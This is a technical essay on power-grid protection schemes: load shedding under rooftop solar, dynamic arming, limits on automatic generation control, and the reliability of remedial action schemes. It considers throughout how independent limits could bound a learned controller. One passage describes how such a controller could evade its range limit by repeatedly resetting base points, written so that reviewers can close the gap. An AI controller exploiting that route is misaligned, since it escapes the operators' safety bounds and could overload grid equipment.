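A long delay can also cause too much shedding. With a 15% deficit, the four-block programme sheds two blocks, or 16%. If each block took 0.5 seconds to disconnect, frequency would cross the third setting before the second block came off. It would still be below that setting when the third timer ran out, so the programme would shed a third block, bringing the total to 24%.

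*Augmentation Under Frequency Load Shedding* (2025), a funding proposal from the local distribution company Powercor, describes how several organisations share responsibility for the settings in the Australian state of Victoria. Powercor ranks blocks of its network by priority, and AEMO assigns their frequency settings and delays so that they disconnect in sequence. The owner of the high-voltage stations then applies the settings. The scheme generally acts in less than half a second, and people reconnect customers by hand once enough generation is available.

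The load shedding programme as a whole has a great deal of authority. Australia's rules require AEMO to have enough emergency reserves, including load shedding, for events affecting up to 60% of demand. Each relay controls only its own block, so a single faulty relay can do only limited harm, but a mistake in settings shared by many relays could do much more.

### Why solar power broke an old assumption

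Utilities traditionally kept UFLS relays armed all the time. This was safe while feeders only consumed power. A false trip could inconvenience customers, but opening any feeder during a shortage reduced demand and so helped frequency recover. The relays therefore did not need to check how much power a feeder was carrying.

Rooftop solar has made that check necessary. If customers on a feeder use 5 MW while their panels produce 8 MW, the feeder exports 3 MW to the rest of the grid. Tripping the feeder cuts off those customers and increases the deficit by 3 MW. Frequency then falls faster, and the next relay may trip another exporting feeder.

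Solar weakens the scheme even before the flow reverses. If the same panels produced 4 MW, tripping the feeder would remove only 1 MW of load from the grid, but all of its customers would lose power. According to AEMO, the combined load on all of South Australia's UFLS circuits was minus 110 MW at one point in spring 2021. Tripping every circuit then would have removed more generation than demand.

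South Australia relies heavily on these relays because it can lose its connection to the rest of the eastern grid. AEMO's study assumed about three such separations every five years. If the state is importing power when it separates, it immediately has a supply deficit. *Dynamic modelling of coordinated UFLS and DER shedding* (2026) explains that sunny conditions can make this harder to manage, because solar reduces the load available to shed and frequency falls faster when few conventional generators are running.

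In Victoria, the annual minimum load under the scheme's control fell from nearly 2,000 MW in 2018 to 1,200 MW in 2022. In a 2023 forecast that Powercor reproduces, AEMO expected it to fall to 576 MW by late 2026. The largest reverse flows came from big wind and solar farms connected behind the relays. Some circuits with these farms exported power up to 60% of the time, by as much as 115 MW. Reverse flows from customers' own equipment were still only around 5 to 10 MW and occurred no more than 2.5% of the time. Rooftop solar had therefore affected Victoria's load blocks more by reducing their load than by reversing their flow.

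A learned controller could make the same outdated assumption, that opening a feeder always reduces demand, if its training simulator contained no exporting feeders. A reviewer might approve the controller because it could open only twenty named feeders, but could not tell from that list whether opening them would still reduce demand. A limit based on the measured flow on each feeder would remain valid as customers added solar panels, unlike a limit on the number of feeders.

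### Dynamic arming

Dynamic arming disarms a UFLS relay while its circuit is exporting power and rearms it when the circuit starts consuming again. AEMO and the distributor SA Power Networks began introducing it in South Australia in May 2021, according to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*. The state government then made it mandatory at listed locations. The Department for Energy and Mining's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021) require relays there to measure frequency, check the direction of power flow at least once every five minutes, and disconnect a circuit only if it is a net load.

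A relay can check the direction of power flow less often than it checks frequency. Frequency may cross several settings within a second, but the flow on a feeder usually changes over minutes as sunlight and demand change. A relay that checks direction only every five minutes can still act on old information. If clouds clear just after a check, the feeder may start exporting while its relay remains armed. More frequent checks reduce this risk, but the relay may then arm and disarm repeatedly when the flow is close to zero.

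Dynamic arming works better when each relay controls a smaller part of the network. For example, a 66-kilovolt circuit might supply four feeders, two consuming 6 MW and 4 MW and two exporting 3 MW and 9 MW. The circuit has a net export of 2 MW, so a relay on the main circuit disarms and sheds nothing. Separate relays on the feeders could disconnect the two that are consuming and shed 10 MW.

AEMO studied three places to apply the check in Victoria:

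- **At the existing 66-kilovolt relays.** This prevents harmful trips, but an exporting circuit keeps all of its customers out of the scheme.
- **On 22-kilovolt feeders.** Relays can disconnect consuming feeders and leave exporting ones connected. Large wind and solar farms can also stay connected.
- **At individual customers' smart meters.** This allows the finest selection, down to single homes that are consuming power.

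Powercor reports that AEMO found smart meters might provide about as much load to shed as feeder relays in areas with mostly homes and small businesses, possibly at lower cost. Commercial areas had few suitable meters. *Distributed Under Frequency Load Shedding* (2025), a proposal from AusNet, another Victorian distributor, rejects the meter option because a central command would arrive too late and many meters cannot detect low frequency. A meter that could measure frequency would not need to wait for a command, so the disagreement depends largely on which meters are installed.

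AusNet proposed giving each feeder its own check, so that a relay trips the feeder only if frequency is low and power is flowing towards customers. The control room could exclude feeders that supply critical customers and see how much load was available. The old relays would remain as a backup with later settings. AusNet interprets the national rules as requiring it to keep at least 60% of its customers' underlying demand (what they use before subtracting local generation) under the scheme's control. It forecast the following results for 2027 to 2031:

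| Arrangement | Lowest share of demand available to shed | Share of the year below 60% | Cost over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 0% | 18% | None |
| Relays and blocking at local substations | 9% | 16% | A$14.9 million |
| Local relays with blocking on each feeder | 13% | 15% | A$18.1 million |

Even with blocking on each feeder, the scheme falls far short of its target at the worst times. Blocking stops relays from making a shortage worse, but it cannot replace the load that solar has offset. AusNet calculated that batteries charging at those times could meet the target in full, at a cost of about A$5.2 billion. Reducing solar output in advance would also give the relays more load to disconnect. AusNet estimates that feeder blocking would cut the solar energy curtailed for this purpose from 488 to 279 gigawatt-hours a year.

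South Australia has used several measures together. The Energy Systems Integration Group's *Distributed PV Integration* lists adding new loads to the scheme and limiting imports when the relays could not cover the loss of the interconnector. When the scheme has too little load to shed, AEMO falls back on the import limit to reduce the largest deficit the scheme might have to correct, much as PacifiCorp must reduce output at Jim Bridger if its own scheme is unavailable.

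These limits were still in force in June 2026. AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) explains that they also keep frequency from changing faster than 2 Hz per second if the main interconnector trips. AEMO expects to lift them in most circumstances once a new interconnector is complete.

### Progress by 2026

AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) describes uneven progress. In South Australia, the energy regulator approved funding for dynamic arming equipment, and SA Power Networks now reports how much load is available at each frequency step. The company is still monitoring feeders and extending dynamic arming as more of them start to export.

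Victoria also reports its total available load in real time. Its transmission company, AusNet Transmission, developed a plan to deal with large wind and solar farms behind the relays and to add new loads. AEMO approved the plan, but the regulator found that it did not comply with a scheme that ties network companies' revenue to service performance. AusNet Transmission then proposed removing the exporting feeders from load shedding instead, and the procedures are under review. Preliminary design work on rooftop solar was due to start in 2026, subject to funding.

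In New South Wales and Queensland, companies still have to work out what metering they need for identifying reverse flows. Queensland's distributor has already excluded some exporting feeders. AEMO planned to start reviewing load shedding across the whole eastern grid in the second half of 2026, and may then revise the frequency settings. It is also adding UFLS relays to its main grid simulator to make studies of severe events more realistic.

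### Arming relays according to power plant output

An always-armed relay can also cause trouble on a grid without exporting feeders. The owners of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant west of Phoenix, Arizona, ran into this when they increased the output of its three units. Planners found that losing two units at the higher output could overload lines between California and Oregon and push frequency slightly below 59.75 Hz. Shedding 120 MW of customers' demand, equal to the first unit's increase, would solve the problem.

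The owners wanted to sell the extra power quickly, so they first set relays to shed load at 59.75 Hz. The relays were always armed, and other disturbances in the West could also push frequency below that level. Customers might therefore have lost power when all three nuclear units were running normally, or when the plant's output was too low to require the scheme. *Wide Area Special Protection Scheme on the Salt River Project System*, by Adamiak, Sykes and Brunello, describes how the owners then replaced this temporary arrangement.

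The replacement scheme measures the output of all three units and adds up the output of each pair. It arms when any pair's total exceeds 2,550 MW, slightly less than two units produced before the increase. It sheds load only if two units trip within five minutes of each other. It counts as a remedial action scheme because it uses measurements from one site to disconnect load at others.

The engineers also limited how much load the scheme could shed. They selected 14 substations that did not supply critical customers such as hospitals. When the scheme arms, substations join one at a time until their total reported load reaches 150 MW, which includes a 30 MW margin. The armed total then rises with demand during the day, and if it exceeds 250 MW, substations start to leave in reverse order. Without this adjustment, the scheme could have disconnected up to 650 MW at peak demand when only 120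 MW was needed.

These limits made the scheme more complicated. Adamiak and colleagues report that its two redundant systems sometimes armed different substations because their measurements differed slightly. If each had armed 150 MW at separate sites, losing two nuclear units would have disconnected 300 MW. Operators at Salt River had to turn the systems off and on again one at a time to bring them back into agreement, whereas Jim Bridger's supervisor handles similar disagreements automatically.

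The new scheme is more secure than the 59.75 Hz relays because it ignores unrelated frequency dips, but it depends on communications and responds to only one kind of event. Ordinary UFLS relays set to lower frequencies are still useful as a backup because they can act on a severe shortage whatever its cause.

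## Design documents on automatic generation control: range, ramp and suspension

Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts power plants every few seconds, all day. Engineers make it safe by limiting its authority, because they can't keep it disarmed until a rare event, as they can with a load shedding relay that may go years without disconnecting anyone. AGC can adjust only a small, reserved part of each plant's output, and the output changes gradually. A wrong signal therefore takes minutes to have much effect, which gives people some time to notice it.

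### The error that AGC corrects

AGC tries to keep one number, the area control error (ACE), close to zero. NERC defines it in megawatts as:

*ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter error*

Interchange is the net flow out of an area over its tie lines, which connect it to its neighbours. Exports count as positive, so a positive ACE means the area is generating too much. *B* is the frequency bias, the area's obligation to support frequency. It is negative and expressed in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, so the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. The last term corrects for small inaccuracies in the tie-line meters and is normally close to zero.

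Suppose an area with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz is exporting 20 MW more than scheduled while frequency is 59.98 Hz. The interchange error is +20 MW. The frequency term, 10 × (−100) × (−0.02), is also 20 MW, so subtracting it leaves an ACE of zero. AGC correctly does nothing, because the extra 20 MW is the area's share of the response to a shortage somewhere on the grid. Without the bias term, AGC would reduce the output of the area's plants and remove that support.

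Texas is a single area with its own frequency, so its operator needs only the frequency term. Most other areas use both the frequency and tie-line terms. PJM operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Under its manual (PJM, 2026), dispatchers use frequency-only control only when PJM's area has separated from the rest of the eastern grid. They can also control to tie-line flow alone, but only if other areas are keeping frequency stable.

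### From the error to the power plant

PJM's computer recalculates ACE every two seconds and passes it through a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. Many of these changes reverse before a power plant could respond, and following them would wear out equipment for no benefit.

A deadband prevents small corrections. In PowerWorld's *Available Generation Control (AGC) Modeling*, a guide to grid simulation software, AGC does not respond while the area control error is inside the band. AEMO's *Technical Specification* (2024) also describes a deadband for individual plants on Western Australia's separate grid. If a plant's deadband is 3 MW and its last instruction was 100 MW, AEMO sends no new instruction until the calculated value differs from 100 MW by at least 3 MW.

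AGC commonly uses integral action, which adds up the error over time. With a gain of 0.005 per second, for example, a steady shortage of 50 MW raises the total order to the plants by 0.25 MW every second, or 15 MW in the first minute. The order keeps growing until the shortage is gone. Engineers choose a low gain so that AGC acts after the governors have settled and does not interfere with them. They also have to stop the error from accumulating when plants reach their limits, because the accumulated total would otherwise hold the plants there after the shortage ends.

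AGC then divides the order among the plants. If three units have 10, 20 and 30 MW available for regulation and the area needs 30 MW, proportional sharing gives them 5, 10 and 15 MW. PJM selects the units by cost and sends a signal to each owner, whose computer divides it among that owner's units.

Some systems send a target output in megawatts, called a set point, and others send pulses that each raise or lower output by a step. These can fail differently because repeated "raise" pulses keep increasing a plant's output until it reaches a limit, whereas repeating the same set point leaves the output unchanged.

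The plant's own controls carry out the AGC order and may be performing another function at the same time. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2024) describes a battery plant whose local controller ignored AGC set points whenever frequency was far enough from normal to activate its own frequency response. The grid operator wanted the plant to add the two responses together. The supplier revised the logic the day after the operator confirmed this in writing.

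### Range and ramp limits

About every five minutes, a separate program at PJM calculates the cheapest safe output for each plant, called the plant's base point. AGC raises or lowers the plant's output from the base point, and the regulating range is how far AGC may change it.

PJM keeps a unit's base point far enough from the unit's limits to leave room for its whole assigned regulation range. If a unit can regulate between 100 and 200 MW and has 20 MW assigned in each direction, its base point must be between 120 and 180 MW. From a base point of 150 MW, AGC can move the unit's output anywhere from 130 to 170 MW. PJM's revised manual, due to take effect on December 1, 2026, treats upward and downward regulation as separate products, so a unit may be available to AGC in only one direction.

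One formula in the revision seems to contain a misprint. For units that provide both products, it adds the upward assignment to the unit's maximum, while the surrounding text and the formula for upward regulation alone both subtract it. A reviewer can find this mistake with one line of arithmetic, since in the example the formula would allow a base point of 220 MW, which is above the unit's maximum even before AGC has moved it.

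PJM also requires each unit to reach its full assignment within five minutes, so a unit with 20 MW assigned must move by at least 4 MW per minute. The unit's maximum speed depends on its ramp rate, which is how fast it can change its output.

In Western Australia, AEMO's computer and the plants enforce different limits. Each plant can report its current minimum and maximum output, and AGC will not send a set point outside that range. But AGC does not use the plant's maximum ramp rates to limit the set point. AEMO expects the plant to limit how fast its output changes, so the output should change gradually even if the set point jumps by 50 MW. The reported limits must also be accurate, because if a plant starts up but continues to report a maximum of zero, AGC cannot bring it to its target.

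Operators need rules about who may change these settings. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2025), bars its control room staff from changing ramp rates, deadbands or gains unless its technical support staff direct them to. PJM requires a new unit to follow a simulated signal for 40 minutes and score at least 75% on two consecutive tests before it can provide regulation. If the unit's owner later replaces the computer that relays the signal, the unit must be tested again. A similar retesting rule would suit a learned controller, because retraining can change its response to any measurement.

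### What happens when AGC stops

AGC programs are commonly designed to pause if an essential reading is missing or ACE is implausibly large. Dispatchers can also suspend AGC by hand. In either case, the plants usually hold their output or follow their base points, and their governors continue to respond to frequency.

If only one plant loses contact, others can take over its regulation. PJM reassigns it to another owner until communication returns. In Western Australia, a plant that loses its link to AEMO must ramp itself towards its dispatch target. If ERCOT loses its whole AGC system, its operators can assign frequency control to one of the companies that schedule power plants.

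An unnamed grid operator in the West completely lost automatic generation control (AGC) on December 10, 2019, during a weekly software update. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) explains that the operator had two control centres with fully redundant AGC systems. Staff updated the second centre, transferred control to it and then updated the first. About an hour and a quarter after the transfer, a critical part of the program stopped at the second centre. The dispatcher switched back to the first centre, where the same part stopped four minutes after the first failure.

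The cause was an alarm message that was too long. A programmer had made room for an extra digit in each of two numbers, which lengthened the message from 79 characters to 81, but the program had reserved space for only 80. Nothing went wrong until a change of more than 200 MW in one measurement set off the alarm. Both centres had the new text, so the backup failed in the same way.

The dispatcher called the power plants and told them to hold their current output. Staff restored AGC by making the program ignore the alarm, and they shortened the message later that day. NERC advises operators to run new code at one centre long enough to reveal problems before installing it at the other.

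Holding output is a simple failure state that people can arrange by phone. It works for a while because demand usually changes gradually, over minutes. But if demand rises by 30 MW per minute, for example, the area will be 300 MW short after ten minutes unless dispatchers order more generation. If operators lose a whole remedial action scheme, by contrast, they may have to reduce power flows before the next fault.

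### When the data are wrong

AGC can do more harm by acting on false data than by stopping. Suppose an area exports 300 MW as scheduled, with 100 MW on each of three tie lines. One meter fails and reads zero. The computer calculates exports of 200 MW and an ACE of −100 MW, although nothing on the grid has changed. AGC raises generation by about 100 MW to correct the false shortage.

Once the plants have moved, the calculated ACE returns to about zero. A dispatcher who looks only at ACE might conclude that AGC has fixed a real problem, when the area is actually sending its neighbours 100 MW they did not ask for. To find the error, the dispatcher needs another source, such as the neighbour's record of the same flow or a warning that the meter has stopped reporting. Keeping the last good reading avoids the sudden jump, but that reading becomes less accurate as the real flow changes.

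Incomplete tie-line data have led to enforcement cases. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports*, the law firm's summaries of the filings, describes a 2012 case in which Louisiana Generating added two new tie-line flows to its control computer but did not activate them in the ACE calculation. Another utility had not set its system to alert operators to bad data from one of its 15 inputs. It corrected the setting within two hours of discovering the problem, and the regional regulator judged the risk minimal.

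Frequency readings matter just as much. ERCOT uses a bias setting of 895 MW per 0.1 Hz, so a meter reading 0.01 Hz too low would create a false shortage of about 90 MW. ERCOT has a separate procedure for incorrect frequency readings, and its operators can check frequency on independent displays. PJM's dispatchers can switch to another frequency source if the main one fails.

Bad data can also enter through a routine update. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarizes a case, published in September 2023, in which an operator loaded a new quarterly model of its grid and an error in translating it made AGC send invalid set points to the generating fleet. Slides by Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describe these as zero-megawatt set points. Operators cut the power used for pumping, called plants to increase their output, and went back to the previous model. These steps suggest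 that the area was short of power, but neither account gives the size of the shortage.

The case suggests keeping limits separate from the program that calculates orders. A unit with a base point of 150 MW and a 20 MW range should never receive an order to produce zero. If the same program calculates the order and enforces the range, one faulty table may corrupt both. A plant controller that stored the range separately could reject the order without identifying the fault behind it. The same separation would help with a learned controller, for example if an independent program moved each proposed set point to the nearest permitted value.

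### How much harm a wrong signal can do

With range and ramp limits, engineers can calculate the worst effect of a wrong signal without knowing its cause. Suppose AGC controls ten units that are all at their base points and should stay there. Each may move up to 20 MW in either direction, at no more than 4 MW per minute. A false signal then calls for all ten to increase output.

Together the units can move by 40 MW per minute, so they are 80 MW too high after two minutes. After five minutes they reach the end of their range, 200 MW above the correct level, and can go no further. In general:

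*largest error = the smaller of (units × range) and (units × ramp rate × time)*

The time runs from the first wrong signal until a person or an automatic check stops it. If a check stops the signal after 30 seconds, the error is at most 20 MW. If nobody notices for an hour, the error is still at most 200 MW. Correcting it also takes time, because the same ramp limit applies as the units return.

The calculation depends on where the units start. If they were correctly at the bottom of their range when the false signal arrived, they could rise 400 MW to the top. To cover every case, a reviewer would have to use that larger number.

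Even so, the effect on frequency would be modest. NERC's figures for 2018 imply that a 200 MW imbalance moves frequency by about 0.01 Hz on the eastern grid and 0.03 Hz in Texas. The first load shedding relays in the previous section's example act only after a fall of 0.5 Hz. The effect on a particular line could be more serious. If all ten units fed the same heavily loaded line, an extra 200 MW might overload it, and ACE does not include line loading.

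Tighter limits reduce the possible harm but also slow the response to real problems. The table compares four settings for the same ten units, starting from their base points, when the area is really 150 MW short.

| Limits on each unit | Largest error after 2 minutes | Largest error ever | Time to correct a real 150 MW shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW at 4 MW per minute | 80 MW | 200 MW | 3.75 minutes |
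| 20 MW at 2 MW per minute | 40 MW | 200 MW | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 MW at 4 MW per minute | 80 MW | 100 MW | Never; 50 MW remains |
| 10 MW at 2 MW per minute | 40 MW | 100 MW | Never; 50 MW remains |

A low ramp limit helps only if someone detects the fault before the units reach the end of their range. A small range protects against undetected faults, but it leaves larger shortages to other reserves and to people.

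Grid rules let an area's area control error (ACE) stay outside its limit for up to 30 consecutive minutes, but the area has only 15 minutes to recover after the sudden loss of a large generator. Under ERCOT's procedure, operators order more generation themselves when automatic generation control (AGC) has no upward range left and frequency is below 59.95 Hz. If frequency stays below 59.91 Hz, they release further reserves after 10 minutes and may declare an emergency after 15. If it is still below 59.91 Hz after 25 minutes, they disconnect customers.

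A learned controller could replace the AGC calculation under the same limits. The 200 MW bound would hold however badly the controller behaved, as long as the plants or a separate program enforced the limits. The controller could still learn to anticipate changes in demand or divide the work among units more cheaply. But it could not respond to a sudden 1,000 MW loss with a large, fast change in output, even if that were the best response.

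The bound would also fail if the controller could change the base points. It might raise every unit by 20 MW, set the new output levels as the base points five minutes later, and raise the units again. Repeating this every five minutes could move each unit by 240 MW in an hour, if it had that much capacity, without exceeding its 20 MW range. A reviewer would therefore need to confirm that a separate program or a person sets the base points, or limit the total change over a longer period.

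## Reliability analysis: what happens when the scheme itself fails

When automatic generation control stops, power plants can hold their output for a few minutes while dispatchers take over. A remedial action scheme (RAS) has no equally safe state to default to when it fails. Train brakes, by contrast, are commonly designed to come on if they lose air pressure, because a stopped train is usually safer than one that cannot brake.

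In the two-line example, 1,500 MW is flowing and each line is rated at 1,000 MW. If a broken part made the scheme trip its two 300 MW units while both lines were working, the grid would needlessly lose 600 MW of healthy generation. If the broken part stopped the scheme from acting when one line failed, the other line would be loaded to 1.5 times its limit. The safer response depends on whether a line has just failed, and a broken scheme may be unable to detect that.

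Planners can easily overlook a scheme's silent failure. In a benchmark case in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (2016), the planning method enforced the grid's limits only for cases where automatic corrections worked, and it calculated an expected harm of zero. In simulation, when the correction failed after one line outage, both remaining branches of the network overloaded.

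A runtime filter that blocks a learned controller's proposed action could have the same effect as an automatic scheme that fails to act. Blocking does no harm under normal conditions, but in an emergency it leaves the grid without corrective action unless the fallback does something useful.

### Two tests for a single faulty part

NERC's RAS standard, PRC-012-2, covers both kinds of failure. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, approved it, and it took effect in the United States on January 1, 2021. Under Requirement R4, planning coordinators, the organizations that study an area's future needs, must evaluate each scheme every five years, so the first evaluations of existing schemes were due by about the start of 2026.

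To pass the test for false action outlined in the first section, the grid must stay stable, without cascading or overloads, if one faulty component sets the scheme off. Voltages must also stay within limits during and after the disturbance.

To test for failure to act, the planner assumes that a contingency has occurred and that one component of the scheme does not work. The grid must still meet the performance requirements for that contingency. In an example from NERC, a short circuit will make a power plant unstable unless a RAS trips one of its units. If a single broken relay can prevent the trip, the scheme fails the test.

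The rules differ for schemes that guard against extreme events, for which NERC sets no performance requirements. The standard allows a single component failure to stop such a scheme from working, but not to make it act when it shouldn't and cause unacceptable harm. Henneberg and Erwin, who helped draft the standard, explain that this encourages designers to add security features such as voting rather than simply duplicate the scheme.

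Both tests cover only one faulty component at a time. NERC's list of typical components includes relays, sensors, communication systems, power supplies, breaker control circuits and logic processors. Automatic arming counts too, because a scheme that fails to arm cannot act. The list contains only equipment and does not include a programming error copied into two controllers, although the reviewer has the final say on what counts as a component.

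### Limited impact schemes

A scheme is exempt from both tests if its reliability coordinator, the organization that oversees a wide area of the grid, designates it as "limited impact". For this designation, neither false action nor failure to act may cause or contribute to cascading, uncontrolled separation of the grid, instability, voltage collapse or power swings that die out too slowly. The word "contribute" makes the condition stricter because, as Henneberg and Erwin explain, the scheme might be only one of several factors that were each necessary for an event.

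The definition does not mention overloads. A scheme that relieves an overloaded line may qualify even if its failure would push the line above its rating, as long as studies show that the effects would stay within a known area. The two-line scheme might therefore qualify if losing the surviving line too would not harm the wider grid. Its owner would also have to show that the grid could withstand losing 600 MW of generation if the scheme disconnected it unnecessarily.

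Owners of limited impact schemes must run a functional test at least every 12 years, versus every six for other schemes. The coordinator still reviews the scheme before it enters service, and planners must check every five years that the designation still fits. This check is important for older schemes because NERC initially accepted any that WECC had classed as local, and the 2013 WECC definition quoted in the standard considered only what would happen if a scheme failed to act.

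According to NERC, applying the two tests to these schemes would add complexity with little benefit to reliability. Similar reasoning could simplify the review of a learned controller. If the grid could withstand both the controller's failure to act and the largest action that an outside limit allowed it to take, a reviewer would not have to prove that the neural network was reliable. But the grid could not depend on such a controller for anything essential, so the controller could not replace a scheme like the one at Jim Bridger.

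### Designs that survive a failed part

Designers most often guard against failure to act by installing two complete systems, either of which can carry out the whole action alone. WECC recommends duplicating everything from the detectors to the trip circuits, with a few exceptions. Both systems may use the same station battery through separately fused circuits, provided an alarm reports battery failures. They may also share a microwave tower and antenna, which engineers generally do not expect to fail if properly maintained.

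Two controllers do not help if both send their commands to the same breaker and that breaker sticks. WECC treats this as a credible failure even when the breaker has two trip coils, the electromagnets that release it. Ordinary breaker failure protection opens neighbouring breakers instead, but this may take too long for a fast scheme, and the protection cannot help if the scheme needed the breaker to close.

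Over-arming, the over-tripping described earlier, protects against a stuck breaker without adding delay. The table shows the effect of arming a third 300 MW unit in the two-line scheme, which needs to shed 500 MW.

| Units armed | Trips that work | Generation shed | Flow on the surviving line | Line loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | 600 MW | 900 MW | 0.9 |
| Two | One | 300 MW | 1,200 MW | 1.2 |
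| Three | Three | 900 MW | 600 MW | 0.6 |
| Three | Two | 600 MW | 900 MW | 0.9 |

With three units armed, the scheme still works if one fails to trip, but it sheds 900 MW when all three trip. Planners must check that the wider grid can withstand that loss, including if the scheme operates falsely while both lines are healthy. If the grid could tolerate a sudden loss of only 800 MW, tripping all three units would relieve the overloaded line but cause a frequency problem.

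A backup action can avoid the excess when there is time for it. If the line can carry the overload for a few minutes, the scheme could trip two units, measure the flow again and trip the third only if the loading is still above 1. It would then normally shed 600 MW. NERC accepts automatic backups, and manual ones if operators can finish within the time the equipment's ratings allow.

Operators can also change the grid so that it relies less on the scheme. Suppose they know that one unit's trip circuit is broken. Lowering the flow from 1,500 to 1,300 MW cuts the possible overload to 300 MW, which the other unit can remove, but leaves no spare. Lowering it to 1,000 MW makes the scheme unnecessary but reduces transfer by 500 MW.

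Utilities differ in how they operate when one of two duplicate systems is out of service. WECC reports that some continue normal operation, while others reduce the permitted flow or run with one system only until they can switch in a standby. Its guide allows either approach.

### Lost signals and disagreements

A scheme spread over several sites needs a rule for when a communication channel stops delivering signals. Suppose the two-line controller treated a missing signal from the far substation as proof that the line had opened. A cut communication cable would then trip 600 MW of generation while both lines were carrying power normally. Channels fail for many reasons unrelated to the line, so a missing signal is weak evidence of an outage. NERC repeats WECC's advice that neither a lost channel nor noise should cause a false operation.

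Some trip equipment sends a continuous guard tone and changes its frequency to command a trip. If the tone disappears, the receiver can block the trip and raise an alarm. A more secure version uses two tones that must shift in opposite directions, so a fault that shifts both the same way does not look like a command.

A scheme that takes no action when its communication channel goes silent is less dependable, because the real trigger may be lost along with the channel. The channel-failure alarm therefore has to reach a dispatcher who can send a repair crew or lower the flow before a contingency occurs. A second channel over a different route can carry the trigger if the first fails.

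Duplicate controllers can also disagree while both appear to be working. One might measure a combined flow of 1,010 MW and arm a unit, while the other measures 990 MW and arms nothing. WECC recommends at least a mismatch alarm and standing orders for how the operator should respond.

The alarm shows that the controllers disagree but not which one is wrong. In this example, a standing order might require the dispatcher to compare both readings with a separate meter and take the faulty controller out of service. If the dispatcher could not tell which was faulty, the order might require lowering the flow to 1,000 MW. Written orders save time in the control room, and a reviewer can check them in advance.

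### The arithmetic of voting

Voting lets the equipment settle some disagreements without a dispatcher. For two-out-of-three voting, an earlier example put each kind of failure at about three in 10,000, and a short formula gives the exact figure. Suppose that, in a real emergency, each of three controllers independently fails to act with probability *p*. The scheme fails if exactly two controllers fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

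*3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³*

If *p* is 0.01, the result is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one emergency in 3,400.

False action needs its own calculation, because a controller may be much more prone to one kind of failure than the other. Suppose the probability *q* that a controller wrongly calls for action on a given quiet day is 0.001. Putting *q* into the same formula gives about 0.000003. The table compares several arrangements using these values.

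| Arrangement | Fails to act in an emergency | Acts falsely on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Two controllers, either can act | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Two controllers, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.000001 |
| Three controllers, any two must agree | 0.000298 | 0.000003 |
| Two sets of three, either set can act | 0.00000009 | 0.000006 |

Two controllers that can each act alone are more dependable than a single set of three, but they act falsely about 670 times as often. Jim Bridger uses the arrangement in the last row, which WECC also describes for some large schemes. That arrangement needs six controllers to make both missed and false actions this rare.

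Over-arming produces the same improvement for failure to act. If each unit's trip fails with probability 0.01 and tripping any two units is enough, the scheme sheds too little with probability 0.0199 when two units are armed and 0.000298 when three are. Over-arming does not make false commands less likely.

### Why common causes undo the gain

All these figures hold only if the controllers fail independently, but a flat battery or a wrong setting may disable every controller at once. Suppose such shared causes account for 0.001 of each controller's 0.01 probability of failing to act, and the remaining 0.009 is independent. Three voting controllers then fail with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.00024 = 0.00124, four times the earlier figure.

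Adding a second set of three with the same weakness lowers the probability only to about 0.001, more than 11,000 times the value in the table. Further copies would barely help, because they reduce only the part due to independent failures. Shared causes also make false action more likely. If they account for a tenth of *q*, three voting controllers act falsely with a probability of about 0.0001, 34 times the earlier figure.

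The western grid operator that lost its AGC in 2019 had two fully redundant systems, but both contained the same programming error. Copies of a learned controller would be especially exposed to this problem, because three computers running the same weights on the same measurements would produce the same output. Voting among them could catch a broken computer but not a bad policy. Training three networks separately would remove some shared errors, but a gap in a common training simulator could still cause the same error in all three.

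A backup gives better protection when it works on a different principle from the main scheme. One example is a simple relay that trips a unit when line loading exceeds a fixed value. Nuclear engineers often take this approach. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes separate "diverse" systems that back up a reactor's main protection system in case a common cause disables it. It also notes that countries have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate.

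### Estimating how often a scheme will fail

*Quantifying the reliability level of system integrity protection schemes* (Panteli, Crossley and Fitch, 2014) uses fault trees and Markov models to analyze the Dinorwig intertrip, a scheme operated by Britain's National Grid in North Wales. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as "the generator does not trip", to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A Markov model assigns rates to changes between states, such as working, broken without anyone knowing, and under repair.

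How long a fault stays hidden can matter as much as how often faults occur. If a part develops hidden faults at a low rate of *λ* per year and engineers test it every *T* years, the average probability that it is broken when needed is about *λT/2*. The 2 appears because a fault starts, on average, halfway between tests.

If a part develops one hidden fault per century on average, yearly tests leave a probability of 0.005 that it is faulty when needed. The probability rises to 0.03 with the six years that NERC allows between functional tests, and to 0.06 with the 12 years allowed for limited impact schemes. The value of 0.01 in the voting example may therefore be too low for equipment that does not monitor itself. NERC acknowledges that some regions used to test more often, and says the intervals balance the resources needed for testing against the risk from undiscovered faults. A correct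 operation in a real event also counts as a test of the parts that worked.

In *Determining the reliability requirements of system integrity protection schemes*, Panteli, Crossley and Fitch suggest using two indices from the process control industry to set the range of acceptable reliability. The safety integrity level describes how likely a scheme is to fail when needed, and the spurious trip level how likely it is to act falsely. Safety integrity level 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, and each higher level, up to 4, is ten times stricter. A scheme that depended entirely on the part described above would reach safety integrity level 2 with yearly tests but only level 1 with tests every six years.

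The Dinorwig study also compared permanent arming with arming only when conditions require it. Permanent arming removes the risk that software or a person will fail to arm the scheme. Suppose, for illustration, that the equipment fails in 1% of emergencies and arming independently fails in 2%. The scheme then fails in about 3% of emergencies, and permanent arming cuts this to 1%. But if the grid needs the scheme for only a tenth of the year, permanent arming exposes the scheme to false signals for ten times as long as arming it only when needed.

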